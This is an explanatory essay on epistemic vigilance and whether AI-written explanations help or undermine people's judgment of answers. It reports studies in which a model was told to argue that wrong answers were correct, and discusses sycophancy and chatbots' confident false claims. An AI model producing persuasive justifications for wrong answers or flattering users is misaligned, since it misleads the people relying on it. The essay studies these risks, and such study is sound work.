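# Do AI explanations exploit or support human epistemic vigilance?

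## What is epistemic vigilance?

Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the mental checks people use to decide how much to believe what others tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave the idea its present form in *Epistemic Vigilance*, with human speakers in mind. AI systems now write a good deal of what people read, and they attach a fluent justification to almost every answer, right or wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether these justifications help people evaluate answers or make them more likely to accept wrong ones.

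A typical case comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026). They asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong. One group also saw a short explanation under every answer, written by a language model that had been instructed, "Your task is to explain why this predicted answer is correct", even when the answer was wrong. So a participant might see a wrong number above a tidy paragraph of algebra that she can more or less follow but could not have produced. She has to decide whether to believe the answer, and she earns 25 cents if she judges it correctly.

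She can ask who is speaking, and she can ask whether what she reads holds up. Judging a claim by the competence, honesty, interests and past record of whoever makes it is the source check. Judging it by whether it fits what one already believes, and whether the reasons support it, is the argument check. (Sperber and his co-authors write of vigilance towards the source and vigilance towards the content.)

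### Why listeners need to check

The case for vigilance is that speakers and listeners want different things. A listener gains from a message if it is true and relevant, while a speaker gains if it has the effect she wants, which a false message sometimes achieves better. Deception is a greater worry than honest error because two people's interests often overlap but rarely coincide. As for honest error, Sperber and colleagues point out that other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so a listener who trusted blindly in everyone's competence might still benefit overall.

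If listeners had no defence against deception, speakers who stood to gain by misleading them would do so, and eventually the average message would not be worth attending to. Listeners would stop listening, and speakers, with nobody left to influence, would stop speaking. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, take this reasoning from the biology of animal signals, where communication lasts only if sender and receiver both benefit. Some animals avoid the problem by using signals that are hard to fake. A deer's antlers, for example, show that the deer is strong enough to carry them. Human sentences almost never provide that sort of proof. Saying "I am not mute" aloud is an exception, but a seller can say "this car has never been in an accident" whether or not it is true.

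Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be filtering what they hear, because people keep talking to each other and on the whole benefit from it. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian disputed this inference. Sperber (2013) replied, in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, that speakers' honesty is itself largely an effect of hearers' vigilance.

Epistemic vigilance is compatible with a lot of trust, though not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. We walk among other people without fear, but we track where they are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone looks drunk or aggressive.

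Some psychologists think people believe first and check later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and sometimes distracted them while the signal was on. Participants distracted from a FALSE signal later tended to remember the sentence as true, as if they had accepted it by default. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants could conclude nothing useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so checking would have been wasted effort. Uri Hasson and colleagues later ran similar experiments with sentences that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. These results suggest that checking takes effort and that people make the effort when the answer matters, though they don't show that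 people check everything.

### The source check

A reliable informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it. Both can change with the topic, the audience and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a friend, Joan, who knows a lot about Japanese prints. You would normally take her word on them, but less so when she is selling you one, because her interests have changed even though her knowledge hasn't.

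Setting trust this finely takes work, and people often fall back on a general impression of the person. The impression forms fast. In an experiment by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. (That is a finding about speed and consistency. Whether the faces belonged to trustworthy people is a separate question.)

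A speaker's track record is better evidence of whether to trust her than her face is, provided the listener knows that record. In a small group, many people have dealt with the speaker directly and can compare notes. Reputations that spread further tend to lose this basis in direct experience. People repeat them because everyone else does, and a listener who meets an unfamiliar source may have nothing else to go on. Deference means accepting a claim because of who or what made it, without judging the reasons oneself. It is often sensible, as when a patient takes a doctor's word, but its reliability depends on how well the listener has checked the source.

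### The argument check

A listener can accept a valid proof or reject a flat contradiction no matter who says it. Most claims fall in between, and she has to compare them with her other beliefs, though she can't go through all of them. Sperber and colleagues propose that she doesn't need a separate search, because understanding a sentence already calls up related beliefs, and any clash with them shows up in the process. The check therefore takes little effort, but it misses an error when nothing in the sentence brings to mind the belief that would have exposed it.

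If you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22, the two claims conflict, because medical training takes many years. You can reject what Lucy says, give up the belief that Gil is a doctor, or trust Lucy less as a source on Gil. The choice depends on how firmly you hold each belief. If a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, you can easily reject the claim. If you had guessed from Gil's looks that he was in his early twenties and he says he is 29, you drop the guess, because he ought to know. The choice is harder when you are confident of both your own belief and the speaker. Sperber and colleagues expect people in that case to make the smallest revision that restores coherence, and Mercier and Sperber think this will often mean accepting the new claim.

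The checks on the speaker and on the claim affect each other. When a claim conflicts with what a listener already believes, trust in the speaker helps determine whether the listener accepts it. A speaker who keeps making such claims loses trust.

The argument check can work on material that the listener couldn't have produced. One of the problems that Palod and colleagues used asks for the integral

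$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx .$$

The AI in the study correctly answered π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47. If it had made a single sign error near the end of the derivation, it would have got π²/4 + 2, or about 4.47, which was also among the answer options, and the derivation would have looked just as orderly. A reader who can't solve the integral could still catch the error. The cosine is never more than 1 and the denominator is always more than 1, so the curve never rises above x². The area under x² over that range is about 2.58, so the integral can't be 4.47.

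It is less clear whether she would think of this. If Sperber and colleagues are right about which beliefs come to mind, someone working through a page of algebra will be thinking about the rules of algebra, and the size of the area may never occur to her.

### How a speaker without trust can convince

According to Mercier and Sperber, a speaker whose listener doesn't trust her enough to accept a claim on her word can try to gain that trust, for instance by mentioning that she is a doctor. She can also argue for the claim by starting from premises the listener already believes, or will accept from her, and showing that it would be incoherent to accept them and reject the conclusion.

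Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but Andy probably wouldn't take her word for it, so she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself. When he considers them along with what he knows about why a man might keep going to New York, he can more easily accept that Steve has a girlfriend there. Barbara's authority on Steve's love life plays no part. Grice wrote of such arguments that "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker.

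Mercier and Sperber go further and claim that human reasoning evolved mainly so that speakers could produce arguments and listeners could evaluate them, with private problem-solving as a side benefit. Listeners ultimately rely on intuition to judge whether a conclusion follows, and in a long argument they do this at each step.

They cite a good deal of evidence that listeners are competent at this. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard arguments for introducing a comprehensive final-year exam. Some arguments were strong, such as data on what graduate schools look for. Others were weak, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Students who would have to take the exam themselves were persuaded much more by the strong arguments than by the weak ones.

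In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% get it right alone, compared with about 80% in experiments where people worked in groups. Transcripts of the discussions suggest that members mostly gave up a wrong answer only after someone had convinced them it was wrong, and didn't just follow whoever seemed cleverest. But the puzzle's answer can be shown to be correct, and members could question one another, so this is close to the best case for the argument check.

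In Mercier and Sperber's theory, an argument rarely removes the need for trust altogether. If Andy hadn't noticed the trips to New York, he would have to take Barbara's word for them, so he would still need to judge whether she is trustworthy. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to look for reasons that support their own side, and they treat this confirmation bias as a normal feature of producing arguments. It does a lot of harm only when nobody else examines the reasons. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to explain why the answer is correct produces this kind of one-sided argument and leaves the reader to do all the examining.

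### What young children can and cannot do

The abilities involved in vigilance appear at different ages, as we might expect if they are separate. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. Three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind informant over a mean one, but children did not understand that what a known liar tells them is false until they were four. They also began to recognise lies from the speaker's intention to deceive at around four, and this ability improved through the fifth and sixth years of life.

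*Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game in which a child had to find a sticker under one of two bowls while a rival, whom the experimenters had introduced as "tricky", always pointed to the empty one. Although the children saw where the sticker was after each round, the youngest had still not learned to pick the other bowl after ten rounds. Yet three-year-olds will reject a confident statement that contradicts what they can see. Mascaro and Morin therefore doubt that these children lack the ability to resist. They think three-year-olds don't use it because they expect communication to be honest.

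Diana Mazzarella and colleagues have since followed the development up to age seven. According to the Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant*, vigilance towards dishonest informants kept improving between four and seven, and children distrusted informants described as liars more than those described only as mean. From four or five, they also considered how well informants checked their own sources, preferring to trust someone who had earlier been wary of a dishonest source over someone who had been fooled by it.

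### What counts as an AI explanation

An AI explanation, in the broad sense the experiments need, is any text an AI system gives to support its answer, whether or not it describes how the system reached that answer. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. A faithful explanation can still come with a wrong answer, because it may accurately describe a bad calculation.

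Palod and colleagues produced several kinds of explanation for the same problems, so their materials show how much the kinds differ. The reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Theirs came from DeepSeek R1, which makes its traces public. For the integral above, the trace is about a page long. It tries a symmetry trick, breaks off to question it ("But wait: Is that property always valid?"), repeats the derivation, and ends with deliberation over how to format the answer. The trace summary is a cleaned-up version in under 250 words, written here by another model, GPT-4o-mini. Summaries matter in practice because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary and withhold the trace.

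The post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the answer, is less closely connected to the calculation. A third model, DeepSeek V3, which had no part in finding the answer, received the problem and R1's answer and had to argue for that answer. Its explanation may be excellent mathematics, and for the integral it reads like a textbook solution, but it can't be a record of how R1 found the answer.

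Cited sources are another kind, and they point the reader to something outside the AI's own text. *Trust Me on This* (2026) distinguishes three forms in systems that look up documents before answering: passages that support the answer as a whole, links from individual statements to the documents behind them, and notes on relevant aspects of the topic that the answer omitted. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) treats sources and explanations as separate parts of an answer, whose effects may differ. A cited source also gives the reader another source check to make, on the document itself, and Kim and colleagues note that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

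### Trust and reliance

Experiments on these explanations measure both trust, which is an attitude towards a system, and reliance, which is what a person does with a particular answer. The two are easy to confuse, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that trust is a poor guide to reliance, since someone may trust a system greatly just because it tends to agree with her, without having assessed its advice.

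People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered their instructors and teaching assistants more knowledgeable than AI but relied more on AI. The researchers attributed this to social barriers to asking a person for help. This kind of evidence is better for learning how students describe their choices than how often they make them, but it is enough to show that a low trust rating need not mean careful use.

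Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) connects both errors to vigilance. A learner who is not vigilant enough comes to believe the system's errors, while one who is too vigilant questions everything and loses the benefit of the system by redoing sound work.

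Palod and colleagues therefore asked participants separately, after every problem, whether the AI's answer was correct (yes or no) and how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs". A participant could give the system a 6 and still judge that particular answer incorrect. Researchers can check only the yes-or-no judgment against whether the answer was actually correct.

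## How well do people's checks work on other people?

If people's checks fail on AI explanations, it could be because AI text is unusual or because the checks were never very good. Hugo Mercier, who developed part of the theory with Sperber, thinks they are good. He argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are harder to influence than most psychologists suppose, and that they more often reject something true than accept something false. Other researchers have found that people are bad at spotting lies, and that they rate a sentence as truer just because they have read it before.

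### Mercier's case against gullibility

Much of Mercier's evidence comes from attempts at mass persuasion, which he thinks mostly fail. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of prisoners in the Korean War. Their captors starved them, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours, but hardly any became communists. The story that cinemas could sell more Coca-Cola by flashing the name on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice was made up. Mercier also puts the net effect of flyers and robocalls on US presidential elections at close to zero.

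He attributes these failures to how little the audience has to judge the message by. Someone who sees an advert on the subway doesn't know how competent the advertiser is, suspects its motives and gets few or no arguments. She can only compare the message with what she already believes, so it will mostly persuade people who already half agreed with it.

People also give too little weight to advice. Suppose you guess that the Nile is 5,000 miles long, and someone who knows as much about it as you do guesses 3,000. The sensible estimate is the midpoint, 4,000. According to Mercier, people on average move only about a third of the way, to about 4,300 in this case. They give more weight to someone who can say how she knows, for instance because she has studied Egypt.

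All of this suggests that people are hard to persuade, which doesn't mean they are good at telling true from false. Someone who ignored every advert and every vaccination leaflet would be just as hard to persuade. Mercier accepts much of this, since he thinks the main problem today is that people reject accurate information. A persuader may also need only a small effect. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees with him that responding to minor social cues needn't make people gullible and often does them no harm, but adds that it can let others manipulate them.

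### Judging other people's arguments

Experiments on arguments are better evidence, because the experimenter knows which arguments are sound. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested 42 students in Paris on three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with nothing to show how clever or confident that participant was.

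Students who had the wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while those who had the right answer switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for a wrong one.

A larger online experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then explain why it was right. People who had been very sure of their answer were about as likely to switch as those who had been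 less sure.

Perhaps participants were responding to an argument that merely sounded logical. Trouche and colleagues tested this by changing the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The right answer is then that there is no way to know, and the argument about Linda no longer works. They showed participants the same arguments as before. Only one of the 26 people who had the right answer gave it up, whereas 21 of 50 had switched when the argument was valid. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that people follow the logic of an argument and not just its wording.

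Discussion helped more than a printed argument did. When 98 Swiss students tried the original puzzle, 22% of those in the analysis solved it alone and 63% solved it after talking it over in groups of three to five. All 11 groups with a member who had already solved it reached the right answer, though in four of them that member hadn't been the most confident. (The researchers left out a twelfth group, which objected that a widower is neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried.) When the students worked alone again afterwards, only 39% solved two new puzzles of the same kind. The new puzzles may have been harder, or some students may have gone along with their group without quite following the argument.

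In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the surprising right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

People can still adopt a wrong answer because their partner is confident in it. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion seems to help most when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about what it is.

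Mercier and Sperber think the group results support the broader claim that people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own. In an interview with Prosocial World (2018), they call the production of reasons in these groups "biased and lazy" and credit the listeners for the groups' success. This explanation fits the results, but a group's success doesn't by itself show how each member would have judged her own argument.

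In these experiments, the people who resisted the bad arguments already had the right answer. Many had presumably thought of 10 cents themselves and dismissed it, so they learned nothing new from an argument for 10 cents. The experiments are much weaker evidence about people who don't know the answer and read a plausible argument for a wrong one, a case that matters for AI explanations.

### Spotting lies

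The evidence suggests that people's checks work much less well on dishonest speakers. In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), Michaelian accepts that listeners watch for deception to some extent, but denies that they often catch it.

In a typical lie-detection experiment, participants watch videos of strangers and judge whether each one is lying. If half of the strangers are lying, guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a 2008 survey of this research, the psychologist Aldert Vrij found an average accuracy of 54.25%.

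People are poor at detecting lies partly because they look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 75 countries about lying, 64% said that liars look away. Of the 46 studies of this that Vrij reviewed, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found the reverse, and 35 found no relationship. Some signs are real, but they are mostly weak. For example, liars' vocal pitch tends to differ from truth-tellers', and lies tend to be shorter and less plausible than true statements.

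Michaelian cites research on couples and other close relationships that doesn't support the idea that people detect lies better outside the laboratory, with speakers they know. Training and police experience don't seem to help much either. He favours an explanation by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who thinks that most people lie without giving any useful sign and a few are so bad at it that almost everyone notices. If a listener heard 50 true statements and 50 lies, and believed everybody except four obvious liars, they would be right 54 times out of 100 without any particular skill at reading people.

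Believing nearly everybody is a good policy if lies are rare. Someone who accepts every statement is right half the time if half are lies, but nine times out of ten if one in ten is a lie. Surveys and diary studies suggest that most people lie infrequently and a small number lie a lot, though Michaelian admits that this evidence is too limited to settle the matter.

He then has to explain why speakers are mostly honest if listeners rarely catch a lie as it is told. Part of his answer is that lies often come out later, through physical evidence or a third party, and damage the liar's reputation. Lying also makes most people feel bad, and it takes effort, because a liar has to keep her story coherent, hold back the truth and watch the listener's reaction. Checking takes effort for the listener too, and cross-examining a friend is rude.

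Michaelian thinks the experiments with children don't show that children can work out for themselves who is lying, since the children tested already had a reason to distrust the informant.

The gap between Michaelian and Sperber depends partly on what counts as vigilance. Michaelian uses the word for catching a lie as the speaker tells it, and treats finding out afterwards as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. But on his own account, finding out afterwards is part of what deters lying, and it is close to what Sperber has in mind when he says that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. If keeping track of a speaker's record is a source check, Michaelian's explanation also relies on source checks, though slower ones.

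His evidence also has little bearing on the argument check. He writes about honesty and sets competence aside. He accepts that people judge well when something odd prompts them to think hard about a statement, though he believes this is rare.

### Does understanding begin with believing?

Gilbert based his Hopi experiments on Spinoza's idea that people believe first and check later. He credited Descartes with the rival view that people can understand a sentence first and then decide whether to believe it.

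Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone then tested whether this affects decisions. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), participants read reports about a criminal defendant and recommended a prison sentence. The reports included statements labelled as false that made the crime look either more excusable or worse. Some participants were distracted by having to watch for the digit 5 among numbers moving across the screen. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, distracted participants recommended 5.83 years when the false statements made the crime look more excusable and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Undistracted participants recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

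Later researchers mainly criticised the memory tests in the Hopi experiments. A participant who has forgotten whether a sentence was true or false has to guess, and may tend to guess "true". Say she remembers the label with probability *d* and otherwise guesses "true" with probability *a*. Her chances of answering correctly are then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{true}) = d + (1-d)\,a$$

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{false}) = d + (1-d)(1-a).$$

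If *d* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.7, she gets 82% of the true sentences right and 58% of the false ones, although she remembers both labels equally well. If distraction then cuts *d* to 0.1, her scores fall to 73% and 37%. Distraction has weakened her memory for both labels by the same amount, but she loses 9 points on true sentences and 21 on false ones, so it looks as if distraction mainly stops people from rejecting falsehoods.

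Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a fuller model of this kind to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, most with a badge marking the claim as true or false. One group saw three claims marked true for every one marked false, and the other saw the reverse. Memory for truth and memory for falsity didn't differ reliably in either group, whereas Gilbert's view predicts better memory for falsity.

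Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, objected that participants in such studies could only answer "true" or "false", even if they had no idea. Street and Alan Kingstone later found that people no longer leaned towards "true" when they could answer "unsure". *Processing of veracity cues* describes that result and one by Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder, who used nonsense sentences like Gilbert's and found that distraction impaired memory only for the true ones, the opposite of what Gilbert's view predicts. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* explains this finding much as Sperber and colleagues explained Gilbert's own result, by saying that it is of little use to know that a translation is wrong.

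Plausibility also affects which mistakes people make. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with sentences about the real world. Participants more often mistook false sentences for true ones when the sentences were plausible, and true sentences for false ones when they were implausible.

The prison sentences are harder to explain away, because the participants were not taking a memory test. *Belief*, a recent defence of Gilbert, stresses that the false details influenced participants' reasoning just as beliefs would. But distraction may have kept people from taking in the labels. A reader who misses the label on a statement in a police report has good reason to believe it.

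*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reports new evidence for something like Gilbert's view. Its three experiments, with 1,020 people in total, were designed so that participants had no reason to assume the sentences they read were true. One sentence was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Participants later judged other sentences, including one that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. That sentence is true, but it implies that astronauts died, which conflicts with the earlier one. Across the experiments, reading a sentence shifted people's judgments of sentences that followed from it or conflicted with it. So people probably don't believe everything they understand, but reading a claim can affect what they believe even when nobody has vouched for it.

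### Why repeated and readable claims seem truer

Many more studies concern claims that people encounter more than once. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, who asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the participants judged more statements, some repeated and some new. They rated the repeated ones as more valid, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

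Repeating a statement reliably makes people rate it as truer, but the effect is not large. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report bigger effects, repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations on average, though the effect varies a lot between studies.

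The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people read and understand a text. A repeated sentence is easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that this can be reasonable, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But people notice the feeling of ease more than its source. For example, they also rate a sentence as truer when it is easier to read because its colour stands out better against the background.

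Knowledge doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) had people rate how true statements were, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised the ratings even among people who had shown on a separate test that they knew the skirt is a kilt. They didn't fully use what they knew, though a higher rating doesn't mean they ended up convinced. The climate study found a similar effect with claims people care about. Repetition made sceptical claims seem truer even to people who accept climate science.

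The effect depends on what people are doing when they read. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that repeated advertising claims seemed truer than new ones, but not when people had processed them with accuracy in mind. The meta-analysis also links the size of the effect to the instructions people get at first reading, and to whether they get any indication that the statement is true or false. This fits the replies to Gilbert quite well. People can check what they read, but they often don't unless something gives them a reason to.

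### Reasons with nothing in them

People may also agree to a request simply because it comes with a reason, even an empty one. In an experiment reported in 1978 by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone with five pages to copy asked people who were about to use a university copying machine if she could go first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% did, and when she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% did.

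The famous result is for small favours, and people tend to leave out the result for larger ones. When the stranger had twenty pages to copy, 24% of people agreed to let her go first whether she gave an empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when she gave a real one. People seem to have listened to the reason once the favour was big enough to matter. Even the result for small favours is contested. Valerie Folkes ran a partial replication in 1985 and argued that people were paying attention to the reason, which Langer and her co-authors disputed. The experiment also measured whether people would do a stranger a favour, which they could do without believing anything she said.

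### Which parts of the theory hold up

The argument check has the best support. People compare claims with what they know, and a sound argument from an anonymous stranger can change their minds when the answer can be shown to be right. It is also well established that people rarely catch liars from their manner, and that repetition and ease of reading make claims seem somewhat truer. Both findings fit the theory if checking takes effort and people do it only when they see a need.

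Researchers disagree about whether listeners' vigilance keeps speakers honest or speakers are mostly honest for other reasons. Gilbert's claim that people believe a statement before they evaluate it looks doubtful as a general rule, though some researchers still defend it.

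## Why might AI explanations get past these checks, or strengthen them?

A person who explains something fluently has usually thought about it, so listeners have some reason to take fluency as a good sign. But an AI writes fluently even when it is wrong. Some researchers conclude that AI explanations can get past people's checks even when nobody means to deceive. Others reply that readers who can test the reasons for themselves don't need to care who or what wrote them.

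### Maynard's hypothesis

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) uses the term "honest non-signals" for AI assistants' fluency, helpfulness and lack of any stake in being believed. He regards these features as genuine, but they don't support the conclusions they would in a person. When a person speaks fluently on a technical subject, that suggests knowledge, because knowledge is hard to fake at length. Helpfulness suggests goodwill, because it takes time and attention, and someone with nothing to gain has less reason to mislead you. An AI has all these features with almost no effort, whether its answer is right or wrong.

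People already discount claims that take no effort to make, such as a shop's claim to be the best in town. Maynard thinks they don't discount AI text in the same way. The shop's claim obviously took no effort, and everyone knows why the shop makes it, whereas an AI's answer looks as if an expert worked on it, addresses the reader's exact question, and has no visible motive. He adds that vigilant people mainly look for reasons to doubt a source, so they may accept it by default if they find none.

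*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) builds a similar argument on costly signals like the deer's antlers. According to *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Mercier is right that it is hard for people to deceive each other, because speakers damage their reputations over time if their confidence turns out to be misplaced. An AI can produce confident prose without that risk. It can also produce the dense jargon that some readers take as a sign of good science.

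An AI's apparent lack of self-interest may matter most to people who distrust other people. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust", in which someone who finds human sources biased or unreliable turns to an AI because it seems neutral or more competent. But the company that built the AI usually profits from its use. Maynard mentions this only in passing, though it weakens his claim that the lack of self-interest is real. A reader properly checking the source would also consider the company's interests.

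### A worked example

Bayes' rule makes the problem easier to see. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose people give a fluent account with 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. A listener who thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and then hears a fluent account of it, should raise her confidence from 50% to 67%:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.4} \approx 0.67.$$

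Now suppose an AI gives a fluent account with 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. The same calculation gives

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.98}{0.5\times 0.98 + 0.5\times 0.96} \approx 0.505.$$

The ratio between the two rates determines how much a reader can learn from fluency. This ratio is 2 for the people in this example and about 1.02 for the AI. A reader who applies the human ratio to the AI will be 67% confident when she should be 50.5% confident.

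The mistake is much smaller when the AI is usually right than when it is wrong half the time. If she starts out 90% confident, applying the human ratio raises her confidence to about 95%, when it should stay at about 90%.

How closely real AI text resembles the example needs to be tested. Maynard thinks language models don't naturally signal uncertainty, because nothing in the way they produce text corresponds to a person's feeling of doubt. That may be too strong. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models have considerable ability to predict whether they will answer a question correctly. If a model's wording reflected those predictions, its expressions of doubt would help readers judge whether an answer was likely to be correct.

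### How the bypass might work

Maynard proposes four mechanisms and expects them to reinforce one another. One is that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, as the experiments on repeated and readable statements have shown. He stresses that this effect can persist after an explicit warning. If so, telling users that an AI's polish means little may not stop it from influencing them.

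Another is the combination of warmth and apparent competence, which in a person suggests an expert who is willing to help. But a human expert earned that standing in situations where she could have failed, and she usually knows where her knowledge ends, as when a doctor refers you to a cardiologist. Maynard thinks an AI's manner can trigger the same social judgments even in users who know they are talking to a machine.

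People may also hand over the job of evaluation by asking an AI whether an argument is good or whether to trust a source. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the related point that search engine users have to decide which of the listed documents to believe, but can skip that step when a chatbot gives them one finished answer. Handing over evaluation seems a more serious threat to the argument check than fluency, because a reader misled by fluency is at least still judging the answer herself.

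The last mechanism is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, which Maynard traces to training on people's preferences. Listeners are used to watching for self-serving flattery, and he suggests that they may miss flattery that has no selfish purpose.

Maynard also expects the effects to be weaker when people are more careful, which they should be if someone has warned them that the AI may be unreliable, if they know the decision is important, or if they have repeatedly seen the AI make mistakes. Knowing the subject well should also help (though he speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable in other ways), as should comparing the AI's answer with other sources. The effects would therefore mainly apply to casual questions on unfamiliar topics, where the AI is the only source.

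These limits are sensible, but they make the hypothesis hard to test in a laboratory. An experiment that pays people for accuracy and warns them that some answers are wrong already meets two of the conditions. If its participants check carefully, the result is still consistent with Maynard's hypothesis.

He says that the hypothesis has not yet been tested directly, and that the studies he cites on persuasion, AI use and sycophancy are only consistent with it. As one test, he suggests comparing how credible readers find AI text and equally fluent human text. He also notes that people learned to be sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, so even if he is right about today's readers, the mismatch may not last.

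### Judging a source with no author

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five methods people use to judge online claims and finds that most fail when the claim comes from a chatbot.

One method is to rely on authority, which Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have because it models how people write about the world and has no separate model of the world to compare the writing with. He accepts that a language model trained only on records of Othello games can develop a representation of the board. But a chatbot has also learned from other writing about Othello, including Shakespeare's play, and he thinks any representation of the board is only part of its model of text.

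Judging people's expertise by their writing style works because someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Style doesn't indicate a chatbot's knowledge in the same way, because developers train chatbots to imitate how experts write.

Another method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on the parts of a subject you already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This works with a human expert because her knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where yours does. But Magnus found that a chatbot's success on one topic was a poor guide to how it would do on the next. ChatGPT could answer well on inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then go badly wrong on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name.

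A reader can also compare several sources and believe only what more than one of them supports. Asking the same chatbot twice adds little, and Magnus wonders why a reader who is going to consult other sources anyway needs the chatbot.

A reader can still reject a chatbot's claim because its content is implausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong even to someone who doesn't know what the thesis is. But Magnus doesn't think a reader can accept a chatbot's claim merely because it sounds plausible. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, her sincerity adds to the case for believing it, whereas a chatbot's text doesn't reliably distinguish an assertion from a guess.

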